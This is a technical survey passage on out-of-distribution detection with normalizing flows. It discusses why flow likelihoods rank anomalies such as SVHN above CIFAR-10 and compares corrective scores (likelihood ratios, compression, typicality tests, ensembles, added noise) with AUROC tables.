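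The sensor's normal readings have mean 10 and standard deviation 0.5, and their density is about 0.80 at 10 and 0.00027 at 12. The map changes these densities to 0.1 and 1 by stretching the scale eightfold around 10 and shrinking it by a factor of about 3,700 around 12. A threshold on the new density could then reject a reading of 10 and accept a reading of 12.

Le Lan and Dinh concede that people rarely design inputs to mislead a detector, but they point out that camera tuning, image processing and downsampling all transform the data in ways that nobody chose with anomaly detection in mind.

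In *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022) found that ordinary transformations can matter too, using simulated particle collisions. Each collision produces two main jets of particles, with masses m₁ and m₂, and physicists often work with the logarithms of these masses. Taking logarithms multiplies the density by m₁·m₂, so a collision with jets of 500 and 100 GeV gains a factor of 20 over one with two jets of 50 GeV. Kasieczka and colleagues used a flow to select the 1% of ordinary collisions with the lowest density, once with masses and once with their logarithms. The two selections agreed on only about 20% of the collisions.

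### Swapping a normal input and an anomaly

One might try to remove this freedom by fixing the distribution in the new coordinates, for instance by requiring a standard Gaussian, as a flow does for its latent vector. Le Lan and Dinh's second proposition shows that this isn't enough. In two or more dimensions, for any two points inside the region, a continuous, invertible map exists that swaps them and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The construction has four steps:

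1. Map the data to a uniform distribution on a cube, one coordinate at a time.
2. Stretch the cube at right angles to the line between the two points, until a ball around their midpoint fits inside and contains both.
3. Rotate the inside of the ball, by half a turn at the two points' distance from the midpoint and by less and less further out, down to zero at the surface. The two points trade places, and the distribution stays uniform because the rotation preserves volume.
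4. Undo the stretch and then the map to the cube.

Adding such a swap to the end of a perfect flow doesn't change any input's likelihood, but it may move an input's latent vector from close to the origin to far from it. The length of the latent vector is therefore not a reliable measure of novelty by itself.

The second proposition also shows how restrictive the invariance principle is. The swap doesn't change the distribution of normal data, so a detector that uses only this distribution must flag the same region before and after the swap. Under the principle, each point must also keep its verdict when the swap moves it. The two swapped points must therefore receive the same verdict. Since this is true of any pair, the detector must flag everything or nothing, whatever function of the density it uses. Avoiding this requires either using outside information or giving up the principle and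 treating the chosen coordinates as meaningful.

### Rare white pixels with a high density

Le Lan and Dinh also give an example that uses plain pixel values. Each pixel has three colour values, and its colour comes from one of three cubes:

| Colour | Share of pixels | Volume of the cube | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shades of black | 99.89% | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| White | 0.10% | 1 | 0.001 |
| One dark grey | 0.01% | 1 | 0.0001 |

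In an image of 15,625 such pixels, about 16 white ones stand out against the black, and the one or two grey ones are hard to notice. Yet a density threshold accepts the white pixels and rejects the grey ones. A typicality test does the same, because white has almost exactly the average log-density.

The density is correct here. The grey is ten times rarer than the white, and the black pixels are spread over a much larger volume. People see the white pixels as odd because they group all the dark shades together. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* makes the same point with 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If dogs and cats are equally common, a model of the breeds gives a typical dog one hundredth the probability of a typical cat, which doesn't help someone who wants to find pictures of cars.

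### The case that the model is at fault

The two propositions assume that the normal data have a positive density everywhere in the region. Zhang and colleagues think this assumption is wrong for the standard image pairs. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the region where its density is positive. If one could collect CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles forever without finding a house number, the supports of CIFAR-10 and SVHN would be disjoint. The true density of CIFAR-10 would then be zero on every house number, in any coordinates, and a perfect model would have an AUROC of 1. On this view, a flow that assigns a higher density to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images has estimated the density wrongly.

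An error that barely changes a model's average log-likelihood can make it rank every anomaly above every normal input. Zhang and colleagues imagine a million equally likely normal inputs and 10,000 anomalies. If a model takes 1% of the probability from the normal inputs and spreads it evenly over the anomalies, each anomaly has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and each normal input has 0.99 × 10⁻⁶, so the anomalies all rank higher. The average log-likelihood of normal inputs falls by only 0.01 nats. With 100 anomalies, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough. The average then falls by only 0.0001 nats, and the model would almost never generate an anomaly.

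Song and colleagues had also blamed misestimation, and gave a simple case in which maximum likelihood produces it. Their fitted Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so its density is highest at 0, even though a value of 0 is highly atypical of the data. Data clustered around −1 and 1 would produce such a fit.

### Objections to the typical-set explanation

Nalisnick and colleagues proposed the typical-set explanation, in which images of house numbers lie in a region of high density but little probability. Zhang and colleagues read this as a claim about the true distribution of photographs. Under that reading, the supports of the photograph and house-number distributions must overlap, and they argue that this has implausible consequences.

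If the supports of the normal data and the anomalies overlap, no detector can be perfect, because some inputs could have come from either source. A wrong density model can also detect anomalies better than the correct one. If p is the density of the normal data and q is the density of the anomalies, a model with density proportional to p/q is wrong about the normal data but gives the best possible ranking, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

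To demonstrate this, Zhang and colleagues treated a published Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, as the true distribution. They generated 40,000 images from it and trained a second Glow on them for 50 epochs. The second model fitted the generated images less well than the first (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45), but distinguished them from CelebA images better (an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96).

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives a simpler example. Normal values follow a Gaussian with mean 0, anomalies follow one with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The true density gives an AUROC of about 0.86 because it wrongly scores low values as anomalous. Moving the model's mean towards minus infinity ruins the fit but raises the AUROC to about 0.92. The same paper reports that, for Real NVP models of different sizes trained on CelebA, the AUROC for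 detecting CIFAR-10 fell once test likelihood improved beyond some point.

These consequences are real, but they don't disprove that normal and anomalous data overlap. Most classification problems have some unavoidable error, and the best model of normal data isn't necessarily the best anomaly detector.

The objection to the typical set itself is stronger. Consider sequences of 100 ones and zeros in which each digit is independently a one with probability 75%. The typical set consists of sequences with about 75 ones. It excludes the sequence of 100 ones, although that sequence is the most probable, about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 ones. If the all-ones sequence replaced one of the sequences with 75 ones, the set would stay the same size and its total probability would rise slightly, so small size and high probability can't be the reason to prefer the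 typical set.

The choice of what to measure is also open, and it can change whether a point counts as typical. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* notes that the origin of a high-dimensional Gaussian is highly atypical when judged by the length of the vector, but perfectly typical when judged by the average of its coordinates.

### Whether the supports overlap

The two sides disagree most about whether the two sets of images have disjoint supports. Zhang and colleagues assume they do, and call this assumption reasonable but admit that it can't be tested. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to either set makes its density positive everywhere, and that intuitions about high-dimensional space have been wrong before.

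The noise does remove disjointness, but it need not change the ranking. Suppose that every possible CIFAR-10 photograph differs from a given house number by at least 10 grey levels per value (as a root mean square), and that the noise has a standard deviation of 1 grey level. Leaving out a constant that all images share, the log-density of the noisy photographs at the house number is at most

−½ · 3,072 · 10² = −153,600 nats

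For a noisy photograph, the average is at least about −8,000 nats. The noise accounts for 1,536 of these and the rarity of the photograph itself for at most 6,430, because Jet's score of 3.02 bits per dimension is an upper limit on CIFAR-10's entropy. The true density would still reject the house number by a huge margin. Zhang and colleagues' argument therefore needs only anomalies that are far enough from every normal image, not strictly disjoint supports. But this distance is measured in pixel space, so the argument now depends on the coordinates, as Le Lan and Dinh would expect.

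The assumption is much less plausible for other anomalies. Any large photograph collection contains some pictures that are slightly out of focus or low in contrast. The blurred photographs that Bomatter and colleagues' flow ranked as more normal than sharp ones may well have a high density under the true distribution, in which case a better model would not correct the ranking. The same goes for a machine fault whose readings sometimes occur in normal operation.

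### Likelihood barely constrains the density elsewhere

Even if the model is at fault, training for a higher likelihood may not correct it. According to the proposition by Kirichenko and colleagues, two densities can agree on every training image while one of them is arbitrarily high at any finite set of other points. Their construction is weak because it sets the density to zero almost everywhere else. Held-out normal images would have zero density, so a validation set would expose the problem.

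A mixture like the one Theis and colleagues described removes this weakness. Moving a millionth of the probability into tiny balls around the chosen points can make the density there arbitrarily high, and it lowers the log-likelihood of each held-out image by only about a millionth of a nat. Song and colleagues also note that researchers often select models by their likelihood on held-out normal data, without checking the likelihood of anomalies.

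Some models fit normal images equally well and rank unfamiliar ones better. Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ to lower the likelihood of chosen unfamiliar images, as Kirichenko and colleagues had done with Real NVP, and found that this did not reduce the likelihood of normal images. They take this as a sign that good solutions exist but ordinary training fails to find them. But the result is weak evidence that the true density is low on those unfamiliar images. If house numbers lay in a region with high density but almost no total probability, lowering the density there would also have almost no effect on the likelihood of normal images.

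### A test with a known density

Nobody knows the true density of real photographs, so Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) created an artificial version of the problem in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*. They trained a variational autoencoder on CIFAR-10 and treated it as the true source of normal images, which let them compute a lower bound on the true log-density of any image. They made anomalies by setting half of the autoencoder's latent values to zero, which moves images towards the dense centre of the latent Gaussian. These anomalies had a higher density than normal images under the autoencoder, so an accurate density model should also assign them a higher density.

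Wang and colleagues then trained PixelCNN++ and an energy-based model on 80,000 generated images. The energy-based model gives each image an unnormalized score instead of a density. Both models ranked the anomalies higher overall, but the energy-based model's scores for anomalies and normal images overlapped far more than they should have. This weaker inversion was an error in this test, although it could look like a sign of a more accurate density, as could the earlier finding that energy-based models sometimes rank house numbers below photographs.

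The experiment can't show how the density of real photographs behaves, because the autoencoder's density is positive everywhere and the anomalies come from a dense region by design. It does show that the ranking of anomalies is a poor test of a density model's accuracy. Wang and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether real anomalies should have higher likelihoods, because there are so few images in so many dimensions.

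A simple multivariate Gaussian, fitted directly to the pixel values, also failed on the same pairs as a deep model. The table gives the AUROC of the likelihood.

| Normal images, anomalies | Gaussian | PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| CelebA, SVHN | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| CelebA, CIFAR-10 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

Wang and colleagues take this as a reason not to blame deep models in particular. That is fair, but it doesn't rule out misestimation by those models, since a Gaussian is itself a very poor model of photographs. The means and correlations of pixel values are evidently enough to produce the wrong ranking.

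### Every detector misses some anomalies

Zhang and colleagues also prove that no detector can work against every possible anomaly, even with perfect knowledge of the normal data. A score reduces an input to a single number, so many inputs share the same score. Moving probability between inputs with the same score changes the distribution of the data but not the distribution of scores. If anomalies come from this altered distribution, any cutoff flags the same fraction of them as of normal inputs, which is no better than guessing.

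The density of a two-dimensional standard Gaussian depends only on the distance from the origin. We can create anomalies by rotating each normal point around the origin onto the line x₁ = x₂, which leaves its density unchanged. The log-likelihood then has an AUROC of 0.5, even though the anomalies lie on a straight line and the normal data form a round cloud. A typicality test does no better, since it uses the same log-likelihood.

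These undetectable anomalies all lie where normal inputs also occur, so the proof doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' claim that a perfect density would detect anomalies with disjoint support. The proof does imply that someone must specify which anomalies a detector is meant to find, and assuming disjoint support is one way to do that. Le Lan and Dinh likewise want researchers to state their prior knowledge explicitly, and Wang and colleagues suggest designing tests for each problem based on the likely anomalies.

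A plain density threshold already makes such an assumption, because it is the optimal test for anomalies spread evenly over the input space, and what counts as "evenly" depends on the coordinates. In the particle example, anomalies spread evenly over the logarithms of the masses are concentrated at low masses. Choosing between masses and their logarithms therefore means choosing which anomalies to look for. A likelihood ratio, p_anomaly(x)/p_normal(x), makes this choice explicit and is the same in all coordinates, because the volume factors cancel. Kasieczka and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate such a ratio, and it performed equally well with masses and with logarithms, but the training sample had to contain some of the anomalies.

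## Scores that correct or replace the raw likelihood

A likelihood ratio needs a density for the anomalies, and a detector trained only on normal data has none. Several methods substitute the density b(x) of a background model, which describes images in general or the features that most images share. The score is

r(x) = log p(x) − log b(x)

where p is the flow's density and low values indicate anomalies. If both densities are correct, the Neyman–Pearson lemma makes this the best possible score against anomalies that follow the background distribution. Other methods keep a single flow and check whether its outputs look typical of normal data, or change the input before scoring it.

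### What a ratio cancels

Le Lan and Dinh's objection that density depends on the choice of coordinates does not apply to the ratio of two fixed densities, because a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same volume factor, which cancels. Models retrained in the new coordinates could still learn different densities, which could change the ratio.

The ratio also removes the entropy term that favours simple anomalies. By the entropy identity, the averages of log p and log b over the anomalies Q both contain −H(Q), which drops out of the difference. The same happens for the normal data P, which leaves

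E_P[r] − E_Q[r] = KL(P‖b) − KL(P‖p) + KL(Q‖p) − KL(Q‖b)

Normal inputs come out ahead if p fits them better than b does, and b fits the anomalies better than p does.

A badly chosen background model can leave the ranking of inputs unchanged. In the earlier Gaussian example, normal data come from N(0, I) and anomalies from N(0, 0.81·I) in 3,072 dimensions. With a background of N(0, 0.9·I), normal inputs score about 32 nats higher than anomalies on average, and the AUROC rises from practically 0 to practically 1. With a background of N(0, 1.2·I), anomalies still score higher, by an average of 49 nats instead of 292. The score still falls with distance from the origin, so the ranking doesn't change.

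### A background model trained on noisy data

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), Jie Ren and colleagues blame the high likelihood of unfamiliar images on background statistics, such as the number of black pixels around a digit. They train a background model on a copy of the normal data with some values randomly changed. The changes damage the objects more than the overall statistics, so subtracting the background model's log-likelihood from the original model's should leave mostly the part due to the object.

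The method needs no extra data, but it requires a second training run and noise of a suitable kind and amount. Ren and colleagues tested it with autoregressive models on images and DNA sequences, and reached an AUROC of 0.931 with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and SVHN as the anomalies. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (Osada, Takahashi and Nishide, 2024) applied it to flows and reported much worse results. The AUROC was 0.542 for the same task and 0.015 with the two datasets swapped, although the raw likelihood is almost perfect in the swapped case.

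### Subtracting the compressed size

A file compressor can also serve as the background model. A compressor that stores an image in L(x) bits in effect assigns it a probability of 2^−L(x), so the file size is a negative log-likelihood in bits. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, use the score

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

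where high values indicate anomalies. It has no parameters to tune and needs only a lossless compressor such as PNG. The motivation was an experiment that *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes, in which they averaged random noise over more and more pixels. The simpler the image became, the higher its likelihood.

The next table shows the score calculation, in bits per dimension, for four inputs to a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues measured the flow's scores in 2018, and the file sizes are made up for illustration.

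| Input | Flow | File size (bytes) | Compressor | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3.464 | 2,250 | 5.859 | −2.395 |
| House number | 2.389 | 1,500 | 3.906 | −1.517 |
| Uniform grey | 0.589 | 100 | 0.260 | 0.329 |
| Random noise | 15.773 | 3,150 | 8.203 | 7.570 |

The photograph's 2,250 bytes are 18,000 bits, or 5.859 bits per dimension, so its score is 3.464 − 5.859 = −2.395. This is now the lowest score, so a single cutoff at −2 would reject the other three inputs. Both terms must be in bits, because a flow term left in nats would be 31% too small, giving the compressor term too much weight.

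The same subtraction can make a working detector fail. With these file sizes, it lowers a photograph's score by 1.95 bits per dimension more than a house number's. A Glow trained on SVHN scores house numbers at about 2.06, so a photograph would have to score above 4.01 to look anomalous after the correction.

Schirrmeister and colleagues measured both effects with PNG and Glow. The correction raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.088 to 0.754, but lowered it from 0.983 to 0.744 in the reverse direction. Osada and colleagues, who used the JPEG2000 compressor, found a sharper contrast, with an AUROC of 0.941 in the first direction and 0.081 in the reverse. Schirrmeister and colleagues also point out that Serrà and colleagues evaluated their score on training images from the normal data, which makes the original results hard to compare with others.

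Unlike a ratio of two densities, this score depends on the representation. PNG exploits the similarity of neighbouring pixels, so an encrypted copy of the same image would hardly compress at all. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* applies the idea beyond flows, using a complexity-corrected ratio with diffusion models.

### A flow trained on images in general

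Schirrmeister and colleagues use a second Glow, trained on the Tiny Images collection, as the background model. In principle, the background data need to include only a very small share of each kind of anomaly. If house numbers made up one image in a million and the background model were perfect, the divergence of house numbers from the background, KL(Q‖b), would be at most log 1,000,000, or about 14 nats. Their divergence from a CIFAR-10 flow is at least 707 nats.

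Real background models are imperfect, and their errors should match those of the flow. The table gives the AUROC of a Glow model trained on the normal data, alone and with each of two background models trained on the general collection. LSUN contains photographs of rooms and other scenes.

| Normal data, anomalies | Likelihood | Ratio to Glow | Ratio to PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.088 | 0.939 | 0.166 |
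| CIFAR-10, LSUN | 0.693 | 0.892 | 0.168 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.668 | 0.534 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

PixelCNN++ is a better density model than Glow, but its advantage is larger on CIFAR-10 photographs than on house numbers. Subtracting its log-likelihood from Glow's therefore lowers the scores of the normal CIFAR-10 images most. Subtracting the log-likelihood of a matching Glow instead improves detection on all four dataset pairs, including the easy one, although CIFAR-100 remains hard.

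The best background may be specific to the field. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained a flow on one type of brain scan and treated three other types as anomalies. The AUROC was 0.533 with the likelihood alone, 0.683 with the general-image background and 0.783 with a background trained on all four types of scan. That last background was trained on the anomalous types too, an advantage few real detectors will have.

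General images can also help during training. Schirrmeister and colleagues add a loss for each general image x:

−λ·log σ((log p_g(x) − log p(x))/T)

Here σ is the logistic function, p_g is the density under the general flow, and λ and T are constants. The loss is small when the flow for normal data gives the image a lower likelihood than the general flow. After this training, even the plain likelihood reached 0.955 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.849 against CIFAR-100. Kirichenko and colleagues had found that training a flow to reject one dataset doesn't make it reject others, so the variety of the general collection probably matters.

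### The last scale alone

If no general collection is available, a flow with several scales offers a cheaper correction, because its log-likelihood is a sum of one contribution per scale. In a Glow with three scales, the last contribution is

c₃(x) = log p_Z(z₃) + log|det ∂z₃/∂h₂|

where h₂ contains the variables that enter the last scale and z₃ contains its outputs. For a 32×32 colour image, z₃ has 768 of the 3,072 latent values. Schirrmeister and colleagues use c₃ as the whole score and discard the rest.

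They chose the last scale's contribution to the likelihood because it depends most on the training data. Across Glow models trained on different datasets, the full likelihoods had an average correlation of 0.99, but the last scale's contributions had one of only 0.26. They also held z₃ fixed and adjusted the other latent values to maximize the likelihood. The resulting images were blurred, with only the overall shape visible, so the earlier scales evidently assign higher likelihood to smoother images.

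For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the first scale alone had an AUROC of 0.070, the middle one 0.135 and the last 0.929. The last scale reached 0.828 against LSUN but only 0.600 against CIFAR-100. The method needs no extra data or model, but it doesn't work with flows that have no separate scales, such as Jet.

### Testing a batch for typicality

A typicality test doesn't assume that anomalies have low likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues take a batch of M inputs from one source and compute

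ε̂ = |(1/M)·Σ −log p(x_m) − Ĥ|

where Ĥ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training data, an estimate of the model's entropy. They flag the whole batch if ε̂ exceeds a threshold. To set it, they draw 50 random batches of the same size from held-out normal data, compute ε̂ for each, and take the 99th percentile.

The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar batches that the test flagged with Glow. It wrongly flagged 1% or 2% of normal batches.

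| Glow trained on | Unfamiliar images | 2 per batch | 10 per batch | 25 per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

Larger batches help because averaging M scores divides their spread by √M without changing the difference between the normal and house-number averages. If all scores were Gaussian with equal spread, catching 42% of two-image batches at a 1% false-alarm rate would mean that the average house-number score is about 1.7 standard deviations from the normal average. The same test would then catch about 18% of single house-number images and over 99% of ten-image batches.

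The calculation assumes that every image in the batch is anomalous. With one house number among nine normal photographs, the detection rate would be about 2%, barely above the false-alarm rate. The test suits a camera that has failed permanently but is of little use for finding one bad part on a conveyor belt.

The test fails at any batch size when normal and anomalous data have the same average likelihood, as faces and CIFAR images do under a Glow trained on CelebA. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches even at 150 images per batch. With a PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST, it flagged 1% of 25-image batches of NotMNIST letters.

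In theory, Ĥ should come from the model's own samples, since they define its typical set. When Nalisnick and colleagues tried this with Glow, they detected no NotMNIST batches, because the likelihoods of generated images were too spread out. The version that works therefore compares new data with the training data rather than with the model's typical set.

### Testing the latent vector

For a flow with a Gaussian latent distribution, a simpler typicality score is the distance between the latent vector's length and its expected value, |‖z‖ − √D|. It works on single inputs and needs only the flow. Osada and colleagues found that, with a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the latent vectors of SVHN images have lengths clustered around the expected value, 55.4, and the score's AUROC was 0.479, slightly worse than chance.

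They suggest that images of house numbers land at about the same distance from the origin as the training data because two effects happen to cancel. An unfamiliar image would normally land further out, but flows pull simple images inwards. In their experiments with five kinds of flow, the latent vector became shorter as they simplified the images. Images made of a few flat blocks of colour land well inside the shell and are easy to detect.

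A vector can have the right length and still look nothing like a Gaussian sample. For example, a vector of 3,072 values, half 1 and half −1, has the right length, about 55.4, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would reject it. The test compares the fraction of values below each number t with the fraction a Gaussian predicts, and takes the largest difference. For t just below 1, these fractions are 50% and 84%. The difference of 0.34 is about ten times the threshold for rejection at a significance level of 0.001. *Linear combinations of latents in generative models* (2024) uses such normality tests to recognize latent vectors that are unlikely to produce plausible images.

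In *Making Generative Models Know What They Don’t Know via Hypothesis Testing* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Kurscheidt and Vergari build a detector from statistics of the latent vector. They first test whether the flow fits the data, in which case the p-values of held-out normal inputs should be spread uniformly between 0 and 1. They then recalibrate the test so that it gives a p-value for a single input.

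Their proponents say the p-values are useful for detection only when the flow fits well enough. Image flows may not meet this condition, since Kamkari and colleagues' flow trained on MNIST gave its own samples far lower likelihoods than real digits. Latent tests also depend on which map the flow has learned, as Le Lan and Dinh show by swapping two points.

### Combining several statistics

A typicality test can miss an anomaly because the latent and volume terms can offset each other. If an input's latent term is 500 nats below the average for normal data and its volume term is 500 nats above, their sum is exactly average, so the test accepts the input even though perhaps no normal input has that combination.

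Density-of-states estimation, which Morningstar and colleagues proposed in 2021, is designed to catch such cases. It computes several statistics T₁(x), …, T_k(x) of each normal input, such as the likelihood and its two terms, and fits a small density model q to them. The anomaly score is

−log q(T₁(x), …, T_k(x))

Density of states estimation takes its name from physics, where the density of states describes how many states a system has at each energy. Because q, the vector of chosen statistics, has only a few dimensions, a density over q is far easier to fit than one over pixels. The method needs no extra data and scores single inputs, but it can't detect anomalies that match normal data on every chosen statistic.

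Osada and colleagues fit a mixture of Gaussians to two statistics, the latent term log p(z) and the compressed size per dimension. They omit the volume term because its behaviour depends on the type of flow. Compressed size alone can't separate CIFAR-10 from CelebA, and the latent term alone can't separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the combined method's AUROC was 0.915 against SVHN and 0.832 against CelebA. With SVHN as the normal data, it was 0.980 against CIFAR-10, so the method doesn't worsen detection on easy pairs as simple subtraction does.

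The choice of flow still mattered considerably. A Residual Flow trained on SVHN reached only 0.660 against CIFAR-10, and the earlier, related i-ResNet, trained on CIFAR-10, scored 0.108 on noise averaged over 4×4 blocks.

Another pair of statistics uses the gradient of the log-likelihood, which measures how sharply the score changes when the pixels change. Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, add two standardized distances:

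|log p(x) − μ_L|/σ_L + |‖∇log p(x)‖ − μ_T|/σ_T

The means μ and standard deviations σ come from the training data. On damaged photographs, the likelihood detected noise but missed blur and colour changes, while the length of the gradient detected blur and colour changes but missed noise. Averaged over all kinds of damage to CIFAR-10 images, Glow's AUROC was 0.577 with the likelihood, 0.416 with the gradient and 0.693 with the sum. Computing the gradient requires a backward pass through the network for every input.

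*Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* takes a similar approach, combining the typicality test with Rao's score test, which uses the gradient of the log-likelihood. Fisher's method combines the two p-values by summing −2·ln(p) for each. For independent p-values of 0.08 and 0.04, the sum is 11.5 and the combined p-value is about 0.02. Two statistics from one flow may well be correlated, and if so, the combined value needs to be calibrated on normal data.

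### Disagreement among several flows

Choi, Jang and Alemi's ensemble criterion uses several flows trained from different starting points, on the idea that they should disagree about unfamiliar inputs. The score is

mean of log p_k(x) − variance of log p_k(x)

taken over the flows k, with low values indicating anomalies. It borrows its form from the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC), a tool for comparing statistical models.

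Independent results are inconsistent. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Osada and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.748, while Bomatter and colleagues' five continuous flows gave 0.332. Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the original success with five Glow models. The SVHN scores overlapped with or exceeded those of CIFAR-10, and neither a different optimizer nor early stopping changed this. They add that nobody has given a rigorous argument for why the criterion should measure how well an input fits.

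The criterion also subtracts a squared quantity from an unsquared one, so the ranking depends on the units. SVHN's average log-likelihood advantage under a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 is about 2,290 nats, or 1.075 bits per dimension. If the flows agree on CIFAR-10, a standard deviation of 48 nats across them on SVHN is enough to cancel this advantage when the score is computed in nats. When it is computed in bits per dimension, the standard deviation would have to reach 1.04 bits per dimension, or about 2,200 nats.

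### The same scores on two kinds of flow

Results from different papers are hard to compare because each group trains its own flows and prepares images differently. Kim and Yoon reimplemented several of the scores on the same data, using both a Residual Flow and Glow for each. Each cell gives the AUROC on single images, first for the Residual Flow and then for Glow.

| Score | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CelebA | FashionMNIST, MNIST | SVHN, CIFAR-10 |
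|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.026 / 0.081 | 0.635 / 0.514 | 0.880 / 0.736 | 0.997 / 0.992 |
| Ratio to noisy background | 0.851 / 0.848 | 0.702 / 0.733 | 0.972 / 0.962 | 0.964 / 0.108 |
| Minus compressed size | 0.794 / 0.872 | 0.625 / 0.557 | 0.881 / 0.860 | 0.991 / 0.527 |
| Typical likelihood | 0.887 / 0.493 | 0.363 / 0.428 | 0.770 / 0.588 | 0.994 / 0.989 |
| Typical latent length | 0.934 / 0.654 | 0.378 / 0.630 | 0.207 / 0.263 | 0.990 / 0.978 |
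| Latent term and compressed size | 0.892 / 0.874 | 0.405 / 0.617 | 0.849 / 0.796 | 0.993 / 0.976 |

Every correction improves on the likelihood for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the pair that motivated most of them, but none does so on all four pairs with both flows. With Glow, the two scores that subtract a background reduce a nearly perfect result for SVHN against CIFAR-10 to 0.108 and 0.527. The two typicality scores leave that result almost intact but do worse than the likelihood on clothing against digits.

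The same method can give opposite results on the same pair of datasets. For CIFAR-10 against CelebA with a Residual Flow, Osada and colleagues report 0.999 for their mixture, while Kim and Yoon measured 0.405 for the same method. The two groups used different compressors, among other differences, but neither tested what caused the discrepancy.

### Adding more noise to less familiar images

Kim and Yoon's own method leaves the likelihood as it is and changes the input. It starts from their finding that noise lowers the likelihood of house numbers by raising their entropy. They prove that if one adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the anomalies only, the gap in average log-likelihood between normal inputs and anomalies is at least

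(D/2)·log(e^(2H(Q)/D) + 2πe·σ²) − H(P) − KL(P‖p)

In the Gaussian example with a perfect model, the bound simplifies to (D/2)·log(0.81 + σ²). When σ exceeds about 0.44, the noisy anomalies vary more than the normal data, so the bound is positive and the ranking of the averages is correct.

A detector doesn't know which inputs are anomalies, so Kim and Yoon vary the noise with an estimate of familiarity. The procedure has four steps:

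1. Pass all normal training images through ResNet-152, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and store the resulting feature vectors.
2. Compute the same features for the new image, and find its highest cosine similarity λ to any stored vector.
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation (1 − λ)·α to every pixel value, with α = 0.4.
4. Score the noisy image with the flow, and flag it if the likelihood is low.

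On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, an image with λ = 0.95 receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, or about 5 grey levels, while one with λ = 0.7 receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.12, or about 31. The flow needs no retraining, but the detector now depends on a second network and on the labelled photographs used to train it.

### How much the encoder contributes

Kim and Yoon ran two controls. One discards the image and gives the flow only the noise, whose standard deviation still depends on the image's similarity λ. The other uses no flow and ranks images by λ. The table gives the AUROC with a Residual Flow.

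| Normal data, anomalies | Likelihood | Noisy image | Noise only | Similarity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| CelebA, CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On these benchmarks, practically all of the gain comes from the encoder. The full method beat similarity alone on only one of Kim and Yoon's ten pairs, by 0.0003. Kim and Yoon don't claim to surpass similarity alone, and they present the comparison with the raw likelihood as the relevant test of their theory about entropy.

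They take the success of pure noise as evidence that entropy governs the flow's ranking. Pure noise also works so well as a detector for a simpler reason. The similarity λ alone determines the noise's strength, and stronger noise gets a lower likelihood, so the flow merely reproduces the encoder's ranking.

The method's performance also depends on limiting unusually large values in the encoder's feature vectors. Without this step, the Glow version's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN fell from 0.977 to 0.912.

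To show that the flow can contribute, Kim and Yoon replaced the encoder's similarities with random ones that had an AUROC of only about 0.76. With SVHN as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the anomalies, the full method then reached 0.816. The flow did improve on the random similarities, but its raw likelihood has an AUROC of 0.997 on this pair, so the detector did much worse with the added noise than with the original images.

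A test on damaged MNIST digits was closer to real use. Across 15 kinds of damage, the full method beat similarity alone by at most 0.009, on changes in brightness, and trailed it by 0.020 on changes in size. Both scores were weak on rotated digits, at about 0.62.

### Requirements and known failures

All the methods in the table below also need held-out normal data to set a cutoff.

| Method | Extra data | Extra model | Inputs | Known failure |
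|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio to noisy background | None | Second density model | Single | SVHN as normal data, with Glow |
| Minus compressed size | None | File compressor | Single | Anomalies more complex than normal data |
| Ratio to general-image flow | Large image collection | Second flow of the same design | Single | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100; mismatched background model |
| Last scale alone | None | None | Single | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100; flows without scales |
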